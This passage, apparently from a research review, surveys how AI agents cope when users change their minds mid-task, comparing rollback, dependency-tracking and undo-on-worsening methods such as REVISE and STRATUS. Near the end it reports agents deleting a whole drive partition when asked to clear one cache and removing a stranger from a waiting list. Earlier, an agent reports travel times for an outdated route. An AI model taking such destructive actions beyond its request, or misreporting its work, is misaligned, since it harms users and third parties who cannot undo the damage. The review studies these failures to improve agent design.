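The Absorber undoes everything after the first conflict, including steps that are still useful. Suppose the agent had booked a photographer after sending the dinner proposal. The barbecue needs a photographer too, but the Absorber would cancel the booking.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise this straight-line rollback in *REVISE*. Their system instead records what each step depends on. When the user changes the budget, it redoes the steps that used the budget and any that relied on those steps, and keeps the rest. In tests on two agent frameworks, it made 31% to 44% fewer model calls than recomputing everything after the first conflict. It needs a complete record of dependencies to do this. In all 48 test cases where detailed records were missing, it fell back on the equivalent of a full restart.

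The Absorber also relies on a language model to judge past actions one at a time. In *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, Chowdhury (2026) found such judgements unreliable when an agent has to decide which earlier results to keep, patch or discard. In one example, an agent searches for hotels, filters them by location and then by rating. The user then asks for a hotel near the airport. The rating filter still seems valid on its own because the user has not changed the rating requirement, but it was applied to the wrong hotels.

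On 188 constructed plans, GPT-4o judged each result separately and achieved 28% of the possible savings over a restart, while reusing 30 outdated results. Chowdhury then asked the model only what had changed, and used ordinary code to find which results the change affected. This method achieved all the possible savings and reused no outdated results, and it did equally well with two other models.

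Once the Absorber finds a conflict, it discards everything after it, which avoids the hotel error. But if the model wrongly judges an early action compatible, that action stays. Chowdhury's method doesn't cover tools whose side effects remain after the agent discards their results, so it isn't a complete replacement.

### Changes of mind outside StreamBench

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested six models on working copies of websites and checked the outcomes with fixed rules. The user interrupted 60% of the way through the task, usually to add, correct or withdraw a detail. When the user corrected a mistaken request, Claude Opus 4.5 completed just over half of the tasks within about 15 further actions.

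These interruptions did not invalidate earlier progress, so the test provides little evidence about compensation. But it shows that agents can fail even when nothing needs undoing. In one map task, the user changed the starting point of a journey. The agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the form, then reported travel times for the wrong route.

Neither benchmark shows how often users change their minds. Qi and colleagues examined 5,825 recorded sessions with coding agents and found 118, about 2%, in which a new message was waiting while the agent was still working. They read 30 of these messages closely and judged 20 to be real revisions. Ten of the 20 mainly called for redoing everything after some point, and six seemed to leave a separate part of the work unaffected. They did not intend the sample to estimate how common each type is.

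### Undoing changes that make things worse

An agent can also roll back without new instructions if it can measure whether it is helping. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system that repairs faults in cloud services. It measures severity by combining the number of alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. It records the state of the service before each repair attempt, runs at most 20 commands, and then measures severity again. If severity has risen, it restores the recorded state.

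This requires every change to be exactly reversible, so the system refuses or replaces any action that isn't. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Using GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems. A version that retried without undoing its failed attempts solved three, and a version that tried only once solved two. The success rates are uncertain with so few problems, but the comparison suggests that undoing a failed attempt makes the next one more likely to succeed.

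STRATUS has a fixed goal of restoring the service. It can't detect that it has misunderstood the user, because a mistaken action may leave every measurement unchanged. For example, deleting 4,000 invoices from a healthy server would raise no alert.

### Repairing or postponing

Zhai and colleagues recommend that designers add ways to compensate for actions, make more actions reversible, and postpone irreversible steps. StreamBench doesn't test postponement. Its main comparison measures how well the agent repairs the result after it has acted. The closest evidence comes from the scripted runs in which the change arrived before any compensable or irreversible action. Neither the Absorber nor a restart wasted any work in those runs, but the runs included no penalty for waiting.

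Repair is sometimes impossible. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 reported failures and finds no effective repair for 42 of them. In one, a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear a single project's cache, and it deleted a whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. In another, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore their place. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

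As in the file clean-up, postponing is worthwhile when the expected harm from a mistake exceeds the harm from the delay. StreamBench can't show how often this is the case, because every run contains a conflicting change. If waiting revealed a conflict in only 2% of cases, roughly the share of coding sessions with a message waiting, postponing would be worthwhile only if having to repair a mistake were more than 50 times as bad as the delay. In the file clean-up, where deleting the old files had a 50% chance of being wrong, it would only have to be more than twice as bad.
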